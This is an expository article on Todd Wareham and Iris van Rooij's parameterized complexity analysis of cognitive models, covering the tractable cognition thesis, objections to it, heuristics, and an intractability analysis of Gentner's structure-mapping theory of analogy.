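# Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij's parameterized complexity analysis of cognitive models

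## Intractable models of the mind, and how Wareham and van Rooij came to study them

Cognitive scientists often describe a mental ability, such as recognising an object or drawing an analogy, as solving a precisely stated problem. Many of the problems they have proposed have no known method that works fast on large inputs, so it is hard to see how a brain could be solving them. Parameterized complexity analysis is a branch of mathematics that can show which features of the input cause the difficulty and which restrictions on the input would remove it. The computer scientist Todd Wareham and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applied it to theories of the mind, at first separately and from 2006 together.

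Wareham belongs to the computer science department of Memorial University in Newfoundland, which lists complexity theory, cognitive science and computational biology among his interests. Van Rooij's curriculum vitae lists a master's degree in experimental psychology from Nijmegen in 1998, a doctorate in cognitive psychology from the University of Victoria in Canada in 2003, and a post in artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen from 2007. Their joint works in Memorial University's *Publications (by area)* include a 2019 textbook, *Cognition and Intractability*, written with Mark Blokpoel and Johan Kwisthout.

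### Cognitive theories as computational problems

These theories are what the vision researcher David Marr called computational-level theories in 1982. They describe a mental capacity as a function from inputs to outputs and leave open how the mind computes it. For example, prototype theory says that a child recognises an animal as a dog because it is similar enough to the category's prototype, or typical member. Van Rooij (2003) wrote this as a function in *Tractable Cognition*. The input is the animal, a set of categories with their prototypes, and a similarity threshold. The output is a category whose prototype's similarity to the animal passes the threshold, or "no" if there is none. Marr's algorithmic level covers whether the child compares the animal with the categories one at a time or all at once, and his implementation level covers what the neurons do during the process.

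Speed doesn't depend only on those lower levels, because some functions are slow to compute by any procedure. A theory that says the mind computes such a function faces a problem even before anyone has proposed an algorithm for it.

Computer scientists measure a procedure's running time by the number of steps it takes in the worst case on an input of size n. A procedure runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². The child's task can be done in polynomial time, since it needs only one comparison per category. An exponential-time procedure may need about 2ⁿ steps, so each additional element in the input doubles the work, and a machine a hundred times faster can handle only six or seven more elements in the same time. The classical convention is to call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time procedure solves it. This convention appeals to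 psychology partly because it depends little on the machine. Computer scientists widely accept that moving a problem from one realistic kind of computer to another, neural networks included, changes the running time by a polynomial amount at most.

A person has a list of weekend activities, some of which clash, and wants to know whether dropping at most k of them would let the rest fit together. This is the Vertex Cover problem. Each activity is a point in a network, and a link joins every two activities that clash. The task is to choose at most k points, the activities to drop, so that every link touches a chosen point. The obvious procedure tries every combination of points, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps for n points.

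Vertex Cover belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here, one crosses out the activities on the proposed list and sees whether any clash is left. Vertex Cover is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time procedure, every problem in NP would have one, and P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal NP.

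Researchers prove hardness by reduction, a fast translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Stephen Cook proved the first problem NP-hard in 1971, and Richard Karp added Vertex Cover the next year. Since then, researchers have been able to prove a new problem NP-hard just by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it.

Van Rooij's worked example translates Vertex Cover into a closely related problem, Dominating Set, which asks for at most k points such that every point is either chosen or directly linked to a chosen one. In a triangle, one point dominates the other two, but a vertex cover needs two points to touch all three links. The translation therefore adds a new point for every link and joins it to both ends of that link. One original corner is then no longer enough to dominate the enlarged triangle, because it isn't linked to the new point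 for the opposite side. In general, if a network has no isolated points, it has a vertex cover of size k exactly when the enlarged network has a dominating set of size k. Building the enlarged network takes polynomial time, so Dominating Set is NP-hard too.

Results of this kind had been accumulating in cognitive science for years. John Tsotsos had found a general form of visual search to be NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP). Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had pointed out that checking a set of beliefs for logical consistency is NP-hard, and used this to argue against logic-based theories of everyday reasoning. Van Rooij's dissertation lists similar work on learning, language, decision-making and categorisation. But an NP-hardness proof gives very little guidance on how to repair a model, because it shows that the function is intractable for inputs in general without showing which inputs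 are responsible.

### Confining the difficulty to a parameter

The classical measure considers only the total size of the input, n. In the weekend example there are at least two quantities, the number of activities and the number k that the person is willing to drop, and the second may be much smaller than the first. In the 1990s, Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed a theory that treats such quantities separately. In this theory, a parameter is a measurable aspect of the input other than its total size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the parameter k if some procedure solves it in time f(k) times a fixed power of n, where the function f depends only on k. Even if f grows very quickly, the procedure can be fast on very large inputs as long as k is small.

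Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable for k, as a simple algorithm shows. At least one end of any link has to be in the chosen set, so the algorithm picks a link and tries each end in turn. In each case, it deletes the chosen point with all its links, picks another link, and splits again. Every split uses up one of the k permitted points, so the splitting goes at most k levels deep and produces at most 2ᵏ final cases. Each case takes a modest amount of work, so the total is on the order of 2ᵏ times n.

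Van Rooij compared the running times for an imagined machine that takes 10,000 steps a second. The table gives some of these times, recomputed and rounded.

| Input size n | 2ⁿ steps | nᵏ steps, k = 10 | 2ᵏ × n steps, k = 10 | 2ᵏ × n steps, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 minutes | 32 years | 2 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 50 | 3,600 years | 310,000 years | 5 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁸ years | 320 million years | 10 seconds | 2.9 hours |

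An earlier table in the same dissertation mistakenly gives the time for 2ⁿ steps with n = 100 as 9.4 × 10¹⁷ years. At 10,000 steps a second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) take 4.0 × 10¹⁸ years. The other entry for n = 100 can be checked the same way, since 2¹⁰ × 100 is 102,400 steps, which take 10.24 seconds. The last column shows that the parameter has to be small, because doubling k from 10 to 20 multiplies the time by about a thousand.

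Better algorithms can also lower the constants. By 2001 researchers had an algorithm for Vertex Cover whose exponential part grows only as 1.28ᵏ. In *The Impact of Parameterized Complexity to Interdisciplinary Problem Solving*, the computer scientist Ulrike Stege (2012) reported that practitioners could handle covers of 200 points or more.

Dominating Set has almost the same definition but can't be solved by splitting into two cases. To cover a given point, one must choose either that point or one of its neighbours, and there may be nearly n neighbours. The remaining option is to try every set of k points, which takes on the order of nᵏ steps. (This bound overestimates the number of sets, but 100 points still have about 17 trillion sets of ten, which would take 55 years to check at one step each.) Because k is in the exponent of n, the number of steps grows faster with n when k is larger.

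The failure of one approach does not rule out a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm, but W[1]-hardness is strong evidence against one. W[1] is a class of parameterized problems, and its role in parameterized complexity theory is roughly that of NP in classical complexity theory. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in W[1], and it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT, the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, equals W[1]. Downey and Fellows showed that Dominating Set is W[1]-hard for parameter k.

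Parameterized complexity also uses reductions, but it requires that the new parameter depend only on the old parameter, not on the size of the input. This rules out some natural translations. For example, dropping k of n activities so that the rest fit is the same as keeping n − k activities with no clash among them, a problem known as Independent Set. In classical complexity theory the two problems are interchangeable. But n − k depends on n, so the translation does not carry fixed-parameter tractability across, and as Stege notes, Independent Set is complete for W[1] when the parameter is the number of points kept. The person with the crowded weekend therefore has a problem that is manageable if few activities have to go, but probably not if all one knows is that few will stay. For a psychologist, perhaps the most useful lesson is that the choice of parameter is a substantive question about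 the situations people are in.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time procedure only if P ≠ NP, and W[1]-hardness rules out fixed-parameter tractability only if FPT ≠ W[1]. Both were unproved conjectures when van Rooij wrote in 2003. The second is the stronger assumption, since P = NP would also make FPT equal to W[1]. In *Systematic Parameterized Complexity Analysis in Computational Phonology*, Wareham (1999) supported P ≠ NP by noting that nobody had found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem in almost fifty years. He had much less evidence of the same sort for the parameterized conjectures, which he called an acceptable working hypothesis that was not yet widely accepted. The positive results, such as the procedure that solves Vertex Cover in time 2ᵏ times n, don't depend on any of these conjectures.

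### Two dissertations in Victoria

Fellows taught at the University of Victoria in the 1990s, and Wareham was his doctoral student. Their early joint work with Downey and Hans Bodlaender was on comparing biological sequences. With Marco Cesati, Wareham also studied how to plan robot movements. That problem turned out to be hard even when the parameter was the number of joints, which had looked ideal because commercial robot arms had fewer than seven, however cluttered the room. So even when a quantity in the input is small, someone has to prove that it confines the difficulty.

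Wareham turned to models of the mind in 1996. Memorial University's *Presentations and Posters* lists his poster "The Role of Parameterized Computational Complexity Theory in Cognitive Modeling" at a workshop in Portland, Oregon, on 5 August that year. Stege credits Wareham's 1996 paper with being the first to argue that parameterized complexity is a better tool than classical complexity theory for judging models of cognition.

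His 1999 dissertation was on phonology, the study of how the forms of words stored in the mind relate to the forms people pronounce. Wareham took five theories of this relation, among them Optimality Theory, in which ranked constraints determine the spoken form. For each theory he analysed two problems, deriving the spoken form from the stored one and recovering the stored form from the spoken one. He did this for many combinations of parameters and put the results in a table, which he called an intractability map, to show which combinations make each problem fixed-parameter tractable.

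Linguists had argued over whether phonology works by rules or by constraints, and over how many levels of representation it needs. Wareham's results suggested that neither choice matters much to the difficulty of the computation, which depends more on the internal structure of the representations and on the relations between them that each mechanism encodes. He also used the results to refute several published conjectures about the sources of difficulty in three of the theories. He claimed no novelty for the techniques, crediting the systematic style of analysis to Mike Hallett, a fellow student of parameterized complexity, and he acknowledged that his maps had gaps.

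Van Rooij knew little or nothing about theoretical computer science, by her own account, when she arrived in Victoria in 1999. Fellows had introduced her to the subject and made the move possible. Her supervisors were Stege and the psychologist Helena Kadlec. Stege credits Fellows with introducing her to both Wareham and van Rooij. By the time van Rooij submitted *Tractable Cognition* in 2003, Fellows had moved to the University of Newcastle in Australia, and he served as external examiner.

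Van Rooij wrote the dissertation for psychologists and explains the proof techniques from the beginning. Her broadest proposal is to use fixed-parameter tractability to restate the tractable cognition thesis, the claim that human cognitive capacities are limited to functions that can be computed with realistic time and memory. The rest of the dissertation analyzes theories in four areas: judging how well beliefs cohere, choosing a subset from a set of options, predicting from yes-or-no cues, and matching visual patterns. In the coherence theory, a person accepts some beliefs and rejects others so as to satisfy as many constraints between them as possible. This task is NP-hard in general, but van Rooij proved it fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of negative constraints, which are satisfied only if one belief of a pair is accepted and the other rejected. Having many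 beliefs would therefore not make the task intractable for a person with few negative constraints.

In *Parameterized Complexity Analysis in Cognitive Science*, a grant proposal from about 2009, Wareham wrote that he and van Rooij had laid the foundations of the approach "independently" in their doctoral work. The description is fair in that each developed the idea on different theories and for a different readership, but they did not work in ignorance of each other. They were at the same university and shared a mentor, Fellows. Van Rooij's dissertation also cites Wareham's papers of 1996 and 1998 as the only earlier link between parameterized complexity and cognitive psychology that she knew of.

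Wareham dates their collaboration from 2006. That summer van Rooij and Itiel Dror organised a symposium on the complexity of cognitive models at the Society for Mathematical Psychology's meeting in Vancouver. Wareham spoke there on theories of language processing, and Tsotsos and Stege also took part. In December van Rooij lectured on the tractable cognition thesis in Wareham's department in St. John's. A joint workshop paper came out in 2007, and a journal article setting out the method followed in 2008. The field was still so small that Wareham could write in the grant proposal that he, van Rooij and their co-authors had carried out every parameterized analysis of a cognitive theory to date.

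## The tractable cognition thesis, its two formal versions and the objections

Alan Turing believed that his 1936 definition of computation marked the limits of what people can compute, and early cognitive scientists treated computability as the only theoretical limit on their theories. The tractable cognition thesis sets a stricter limit, because a computable function may still take more time to compute than anyone has.

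Van Rooij's argument for the thesis has three premises. First, a cognitive capacity can be described as the computation of a function. Second, people exercise the capacity on the inputs they meet in life with limited time and memory, because every step in a brain takes time and the space inside it is finite. Third, no physical system can compute an intractable function for all its inputs within such limits. A theory that assigns an intractable function to the mind is therefore wrong as it stands. Van Rooij means this test to complement experiments by narrowing the vast range of possible theories beforehand, which is useful when the processes are hard to observe.

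### Polynomial time or fixed-parameter tractability

The argument so far leaves "tractable" undefined. A function is usually considered tractable if it can be computed in polynomial time. Van Rooij calls the claim that minds compute only such functions the P-cognition thesis. The philosopher Marcello Frixione argued for it explicitly in 2001, but many researchers had already relied on it. They had reacted to hardness results in three different ways.

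Some researchers rejected the intractable theory, as Oaksford and Chater did with logic-based theories of reasoning. Others revised it. Hector Levesque also recognised that general logic problems are intractable but concluded that the logic needed adjusting, and Tsotsos added prior information to his model of visual search to narrow the search. A third group kept the theory unchanged and supposed that the mind uses a fast, inexact procedure, as Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt did with the coherence theory of belief.

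Van Rooij thinks revision is the only sensible reaction. One hardness result counts against a function, not against the framework it belongs to. Oaksford and Chater admit that their own preferred framework, Bayesian inference, has hardness results too.

She also thinks polynomial time is the wrong criterion for tractability. Her FPT-cognition thesis is that the functions minds compute are fixed-parameter tractable for one or more parameters that are small enough in practice. Every polynomial-time function meets this condition, whatever the parameter. Vertex Cover, the problem of dropping at most k activities so that none of the rest clash, also qualifies if k stays small, but the P-cognition thesis excludes it. If people compute such functions, psychologists who accept the P-cognition thesis will reject true theories.

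An NP-hard function needs some restriction under either version. The P-cognition thesis requires the restricted function to be computable in polynomial time, while the FPT-cognition thesis requires the theorist to name parameters that stay small. Fixed-parameter tractability is a stricter demand than being polynomial for each fixed value of a parameter k. For example, a procedure that takes nᵏ steps is polynomial when k is fixed at 10, but it is far too slow for large inputs, and fixed-parameter tractability excludes this kind of growth.

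### What "small enough" means

Any solvable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input, because f can account for all the running time. Van Rooij put "small enough" into the thesis to exclude such trivial cases, but she gave no number. Researchers can bound f mathematically, but they need observation and psychological theory to find out what values the parameter takes in people's lives.

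Both matter a great deal. A parameter of 20 multiplies the work by about a million if f(k) is 2ᵏ, and by about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ if f(k) is k!, the product of the whole numbers up to k. Van Rooij showed that finding the order of yes-or-no cues that gives the fewest wrong predictions about a set of objects is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of objects. Yet she calls the running time impractical even for fairly small numbers of objects. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) warns that it takes judgement to call a fixed-parameter tractable problem efficiently solvable, though it adds that f grows at a reasonable rate for most known examples.

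All this makes the thesis hard to test as a whole. If people easily perform a task that some theory models with an intractable function, van Rooij answers that either the theory models the task wrongly or the criterion of tractability is wrong, so no single observation of this kind could refute the claim that cognition is tractable. She allows that the claim could fail in the long run. If cognition systematically defied tractable description, she would count that as evidence that minds don't compute.

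Particular applications are easier to test. If a psychologist explains people's success by a parameter that stays below 10, they have to show that it stays below 10 in ordinary life, and they can raise it in an experiment to check whether people do worse. Without such evidence the explanation has little value, because a theorist can usually find some suitable parameter afterwards. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a survey chapter, reports several cases in which the P-cognition thesis fails and the FPT version holds, and one case in social reasoning where how hard people find a task doesn't match its computational complexity.

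### Objections to the premises

Some critics deny that cognition is computation. Often they mean only that it isn't the manipulation of symbols by rules. This doesn't undermine the argument, because complexity analysis also applies to neural networks and dynamical models. Van Rooij concedes more to critics who say that some cognitive systems compute no function at all. Her analysis doesn't cover a system that cycles through its states forever without producing an output.

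A bolder objection is that minds turn inputs into outputs by some physical means other than computation. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles quickly find the shortest network connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) reply that such claims have not held up. They add that even quantum computers have no known way of solving NP-hard problems in polynomial time, so a brain that could would have powers nobody can explain.

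Other critics say that real inputs are often small. Van Rooij agrees, and her thesis covers these cases because input size can itself be the parameter. But a person has many beliefs and a visual image has many points, so the objection doesn't apply to capacities that work on beliefs or images.

Inputs may also be large but rarely hard. Complexity theorists count steps in the worst case, so a function may be NP-hard because of inputs that never occur in practice. Van Rooij answers that if the worst inputs never occur, theorists should say so, and the function restricted to the remaining inputs will have its own worst case. She adds that averaging often changes little. For example, an exhaustive search for one subset among 2ⁿ checks about half of them on average, which is still exponentially many. Her first answer is better, because this example covers only exhaustive search, and a cleverer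 procedure might be fast on typical inputs.

The philosopher Richard Samuels complained that almost every interesting problem is hard in the worst case, so the criterion mainly picks out problems of no interest to a computational account of cognition. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), which Wareham and van Rooij co-wrote, accepts that unfortunate combinations of parameter values may be causing the hardness. It argues that this makes the analysis useful, since it can identify the combinations that a theory has to rule out.

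Another common objection is that brains work in parallel. But with a procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps, parallel processors help as little as a faster machine does. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even if each were a complete processor and they divided the work perfectly, they could handle only about 36 more elements than a single processor could in the same time. To keep the running time from growing, the number of processors would have to double with each added element, and the brain would run out of room for them.

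Randomness doesn't solve the problem either. The N in NP stands for "nondeterministic", and computer scientists count a nondeterministic machine as solving a problem if any one of its possible runs reaches the right answer. A machine that chose its run at random might have only a minute chance of choosing one that does, so the name is no reason to think that noisy brains are suited to such problems.

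Some psychologists think that even polynomial time is too loose a limit. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt wrote in 1999 that tasks seemed excessively complicated to them if the number of steps grew faster than n². Van Rooij replies that even fairly simple strategies can take n² steps, and that a procedure whose steps grow exponentially only in a small parameter may be faster. If the parameter k is 10, for example, a procedure that takes 2ᵏ + n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps once n reaches 33. Still, a function can be tractable in either formal sense and be far too slow for a decision that people make in half a second, so the tractability requirement can rule a theory out, but meeting it is only weak evidence for the theory.

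### Heuristics and approximations

The most common reply to the thesis is that people don't compute the intractable function exactly. They might use a heuristic, which is fast but has no proven bound on how far its output can be from the output the theory specifies, or an approximation algorithm, which has such a bound.

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that a heuristic can't explain how people compute an intractable function, because it computes a different function. Suppose a psychologist claims that people find the most coherent way of accepting and rejecting their beliefs, and that they do this using a fast heuristic. For some sets of beliefs, the heuristic gives a different answer, so the two claims make conflicting predictions. The psychologist could restore consistency by saying that people compute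 whatever the heuristic computes, but that would be a new theory that no longer includes the intractable function.

One possible defence is that the heuristic rarely fails. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard function fails on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those inputs would make it an exact polynomial-time procedure. Infinitely many failures can still be rare, though, and a person meets only finitely many inputs in a lifetime. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that if the failures never matter in practice, the theorist should say which inputs do matter and claim only that people compute the function for those. That would again be a revised theory, and someone would have to show that it is tractable.

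Another defence is that the heuristic's answer is always close to the right one. In the coherence theory, an answer marks each belief as accepted or rejected, so one can measure closeness by counting the beliefs that two answers mark differently. Suppose a fast procedure always came within two beliefs of the best answer. For 100 beliefs, only 5,050 other answers differ from its output in one or two places. A second procedure could quickly count the constraints each satisfies and pick the best. Together the two procedures would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The same reasoning works for any fixed number of differences, but it doesn't cover answers that satisfy nearly as many constraints as the best one while marking the beliefs quite differently. For approximations in general, van Rooij had proposed in her dissertation that theorists decide how much accuracy the task requires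 and write that into the theory.

Using several heuristics doesn't help, even if for every input at least one of them gives the right answer. If the mind could also quickly pick out that answer, the collection would be a fast, exact procedure.

Lowering the standard of success is a genuine revision, and van Rooij and colleagues approve of Christopher Cherniak and Gerd Gigerenzer for replacing ideal rationality with something more modest. But they warn that "good enough" can be as intractable as perfect. Their example is Satisfiability, Cook's original NP-hard problem, which asks whether the variables in a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c" can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. The problem generally stays intractable even if the answer only has to beat a coin toss by a fixed margin, or if only some chosen number of conditions must be met. If each condition has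 at most two variables, however, the problem can be solved perfectly in polynomial time. Meeting as many of these two-variable conditions as possible is NP-hard again, but meeting a fairly small number of them is manageable.

### Acting "as if" calculating

Chater and Oaksford defended intractable theories in a different way. They work in the tradition of rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990. The theorist specifies a cognitive system's goals and environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, and derives the optimal behaviour. Chater and Oaksford acknowledged that the resulting functions are typically intractable for complex problems, but saw no contradiction because they regarded the optimal function as "an explanatory tool, not part of an agent's cognitive equipment". People may act as if they had made the rational calculations,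 just as birds fly without calculating aerodynamics.

Van Rooij and colleagues examined five possible meanings of "as if" here, including that minds work by something other than computation. If people compute the function unconsciously or with a neural network, the function is still intractable, since NP-hardness applies to every procedure. If evolution or learning worked out the answers in advance, people would need stored answers for sentences and scenes that nobody had ever encountered. If people use heuristics, the conflicting predictions arise again.

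That leaves approximation with a guaranteed bound. An approximate answer may resemble the best one in structure, come close to it in value, or have a high probability of being the best. Some intractable functions allow one of these kinds of approximation, but the authors consider them exceptions. Computing probabilities exactly in Bayesian networks, a common way of representing probabilities in rational analysis, is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too.

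The authors do accept one kind of "as if". A function that is intractable in general may be tractable for the inputs that people normally meet. People then behave exactly as if they were computing the general function within that range, but may fail outside it, as a bird may fail to fly in a violent storm. The authors therefore suggest adding a step to Anderson's method. If the derived function is intractable, the theorist puts plausible bounds on its parameters and analyses it again.

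They also grant that an intractable function can be a useful working hypothesis for a while. The purpose of a computational-level theory remains in dispute. The thesis applies to a theory that is meant to describe what the mind computes. Intractability does less harm to a theory that only roughly summarises behaviour, but such a theory doesn't explain how people manage to behave that way.

### Where good heuristics come from

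Gigerenzer and his colleagues avoid the conflict by giving up the optimal function. They believe people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each of which works well in the right environment. One such heuristic is to expect the more famous tennis player to win. They consider tractability one of this view's strengths. They write, in a passage that Rich and colleagues quote, that a model's computations "need to be tractable in the real world in which people live", and they reject Bayesian belief networks as intractable.

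Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend a rival view, resource-rationality, on which people make the best use of limited time and computing power. Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and Thorsten Pachur object that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this harder problem directly, because evolution has already given them a good way of making most of their decisions. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, quote both sides and point out that both depend on evolution to supply good heuristics.

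In 2019, Rich and colleagues had already asked how hard it is to find a good toolbox, whether by evolution, learning or both. In their model, an environment is a set of situations, each defined by which events are present and which actions would be satisfactory. A heuristic is a chain of checks, each of which takes a certain action if a certain event is present and otherwise passes to the next check. Another chain of the same kind chooses which heuristic to use. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that picks a satisfactory action in at least a given share of the situations. With ten actions and ten events there are about 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. That number doesn't by itself make the search intractable, but Rich and colleagues proved the task NP-hard by a reduction from Dominating Set.

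The task is NP-hard for any fixed share above zero. It remains so even if a suitable toolbox is certain to exist. Gradual change doesn't help either: the task is still intractable if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time and the previous toolbox suited the previous environment. A small change in the environment may require changes throughout the toolbox, so a process of small improvements can get stuck. The task can be NP-hard even when there are only two actions and exactly one is right in each situation. (That last result can apply only to shares above one half, since always taking the action that is right more often succeeds at least half the time.)

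One objection is that people use heuristics successfully, so evolution must have found them. The authors accept that it may have, but they don't think luck explains it. If a coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, one should suspect that the coin is biased before attributing the run to chance. They also note that researchers choose both the tasks and the environments in their examples of successful heuristics. A correlation between fame and winning makes it sensible to bet on the famous player, but it doesn't explain how people came to have that heuristic.

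In 2020 Rich and colleagues extended the hardness result to resource-rational minds and to minds made up entirely of specialised modules. They found that classical rationality, by contrast, is tractable to evolve, because it requires only one general-purpose program that searches all the options for the best one. Running that program, however, could take an individual an astronomically long time. Under the other theories, thinking is easy for the individual, but evolving a mind that can do it is intractable.

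These results don't refute the toolbox theory, and Rich and colleagues don't claim they do. The proofs concern a process that has to work in every environment the model allows, whereas human ancestors lived in only some of them. Toolbox theorists can therefore do what van Rooij asks of other theorists and specify which features of real environments make good heuristics easy to find. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in this way, but in 2020 they could only speculate about how.

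## How to find what makes a model intractable: the method applied to analogy

Van Rooij asks theorists with intractable functions to say which inputs people really face. They first need to know which restrictions on the input would make the function tractable, and intuition is a poor guide to that. Van Rooij and Wareham set out a systematic method for finding these restrictions in *Parameterized Complexity in Cognitive Modeling: Foundations, Applications and Opportunities* (2008, *Computer Journal* 51, 385–404). Wareham cites the article in his grant proposal as a summary of the method's foundations.

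### From a theory to an intractability map

An analysis has six steps:

1. Write the theory as a computational problem with an exact input and output.
2. Prove that the problem is NP-hard, or find a proof in the literature.
3. List parameters that may be small in the situations people face.
4. For each set of these parameters, prove that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable by giving an algorithm, or that it is W[1]-hard by giving a parameterized reduction.
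5. Enter the results in an intractability map like those in Wareham's dissertation.
6. Revise the theory in the light of the map and analyse the new version.

For the third step, Wareham recommends searching the literature and the problem's applications for quantities that stay small in practice. A theorist who repeats the analysis after a revision may also add parameters. If the aim is to write software, Wareham adds the steps of finding the best fixed-parameter tractable algorithms and testing them on simulated and real data.

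The fourth step deals with sets of parameters because restricting two parameters together can make a problem tractable when restricting either one alone doesn't. Suppose the person with the crowded weekend wants to keep at least k activities that don't clash. This is Independent Set, which is W[1]-hard for k. Another possible parameter is d, the largest number of clashes any activity has. A small d isn't enough by itself either, since the problem is NP-hard even if no activity clashes with more than four others.

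In her dissertation, van Rooij shows that k and d together are enough. For any activity on the list, a largest possible selection must contain either that activity or one that clashes with it, because otherwise the person could add the activity and have a larger selection. That leaves at most d + 1 options, each of which fills one of the k places. Repeating this choice until all k places are filled produces at most (d + 1)ᵏ cases. If d is 4 and k is 5, there are at most 3,125 cases, however long the list is.

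With m parameters there are 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty sets to classify, or 1,023 for ten parameters, but one proof often classifies many of them. If small values of some parameters make a problem tractable, it stays tractable when other parameters are small too. A tractability result for one set therefore also holds for every set that contains it, and an intractability result also holds for every non-empty subset.

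A set of parameters is a source of intractability if the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for that set but not for any proper subset of it. The set {k, d} is a source for Independent Set, assuming that FPT ≠ W[1]. If the number of outdoor activities were added as a parameter, the problem would still be fixed-parameter tractable, but the larger set wouldn't be a source because the new parameter is unnecessary.

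A problem may have several sources of intractability. Van Rooij points out that the size of the whole input is always one, and there may be others with no parameter in common. An input can thus be easy even when the parameters of one source are large, because those of another are small. Calling a source responsible for the difficulty means that, all else being equal, large values of its parameters make the problem hard and small values make it easy. The qualification "all else being equal" comes from *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (2008), by van Rooij, Evans, Moritz Müller, Jason Gedge and Wareham, which demonstrated the method on a well-known theory of analogy.

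### Gentner's theory of analogy

Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people draw an analogy by matching the relations in one situation with those in another. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system matches the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet, because the electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun.

The theory represents each situation as a network. The objects are at the bottom and have order 0. The predicates above them stand for properties and relations, and each is linked to its arguments, the things it applies to. A predicate's order is one more than the highest order among its arguments. In the solar system, the masses of the sun and the planet have order 1. "Greater", which compares the two masses, has order 2. An "and" that joins this comparison to the sun's attraction has order 3, and a "cause" that links the "and" to the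 planet's revolution has order 4.

The input to the structure-mapping problem is two such networks, and the output is the best structurally consistent mapping between them. In a consistent mapping, each node has at most one partner, and if two predicates are partners, their arguments must be partners too. One mapping is better than another if it matches relatively more higher-order predicates, so analogies that preserve whole systems of relations rank above those that preserve isolated facts.

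If both networks have n nodes, there are C(n, k) ways to choose k nodes from each, and k! ways to pair the chosen nodes. The number of possible mappings is the sum of C(n, k)² × k! for k from 0 to n. Two networks of 6 nodes have 13,327 possible mappings. Two networks of 18 nodes have about 3 × 10¹⁸, more than the number of seconds since the universe began. Tony Veale and Mark Keane showed in 1997 that the problem is NP-hard.

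### What one program's running times suggested

Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner described their structure-mapping program in 1989. The program took longer to match a composer with a general than to match the solar system with an atom. The composer controls an orchestra whose percussion includes a drum, just as the general controls an army whose artillery includes a cannon. The table compares the two examples and, where their values differ, gives the larger network's value first.

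| Parameter | Solar system and atom | Composer and general |
|---|---|---|
| n, nodes | 11 and 9 | 11 |
| h, height (the highest order) | 4 and 3 | 1 |
| n/h, flatness | 2.75 and 3 | 11 |
| p, predicates | 9 and 7 | 5 |
| r, root predicates (not arguments of any other) | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| s, non-root predicates | 7 and 4 | 0 |
| o, objects | 2 | 6 |
| f, occurrences of the same predicate label | 2 | 3 |
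| a, arguments per predicate | 2 | 2 |

(For the atom, the original table gives s as 5, but 7 predicates minus 3 roots leaves 4.)

Falkenhainer and colleagues conjectured that a network's height affected running time more than its number of nodes, and that flat networks, which have little or no nesting of predicates, took the longest. They also thought that repetitiveness mattered more than size. The composer example is flatter and more repetitive than the solar system example, but it also has more root predicates and three times as many objects, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference slowed the program down.

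More examples would have helped to separate these possibilities, but they would still have concerned only one program. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a slow program doesn't show that the problem is hard for the same inputs, since another program may solve it quickly. For example, if one program is fast on tall networks and slow on flat ones, and a second is the reverse, then running both side by side and stopping when either finishes would be fast on both kinds. A W[1]-hardness proof, by contrast, covers every possible algorithm.

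### The seven results

A predicate is ordered if the order of its arguments matters, as it does for "greater" but not for "and". Van Rooij and colleagues proved four results for networks of any kind, two for networks with only ordered predicates, and a final general one.

| Networks | Parameter set | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | {h, a, f, s} | No |
| Any | {n/h} | No |
| Any | {n₁}, nodes in the larger network | Yes |
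| Any | {n₂, r, h, a, p}, where n₂ is the nodes in the smaller network | No |
| Ordered predicates only | {o} | Yes |
| Ordered predicates only | The four sets in the first four rows | Same answers as above |
| Any | {o} | Yes |

The first result applies to all 15 non-empty subsets of {h, a, f, s}, because a problem that is intractable for the full set of parameters is also intractable for each subset. The problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable even when a network is low and has few arguments per predicate, few repeated labels and few non-root predicates.

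This rules out one version of the conjecture about repetitiveness. Repeated predicate labels can't fully explain the difficulty, though other kinds of repetition might matter. In 1998, Graeme Halford and colleagues found evidence that limits such as those of working memory keep the number of arguments small in people's mental representations, but the result shows that a small number of arguments isn't enough to make Gentner's function tractable.

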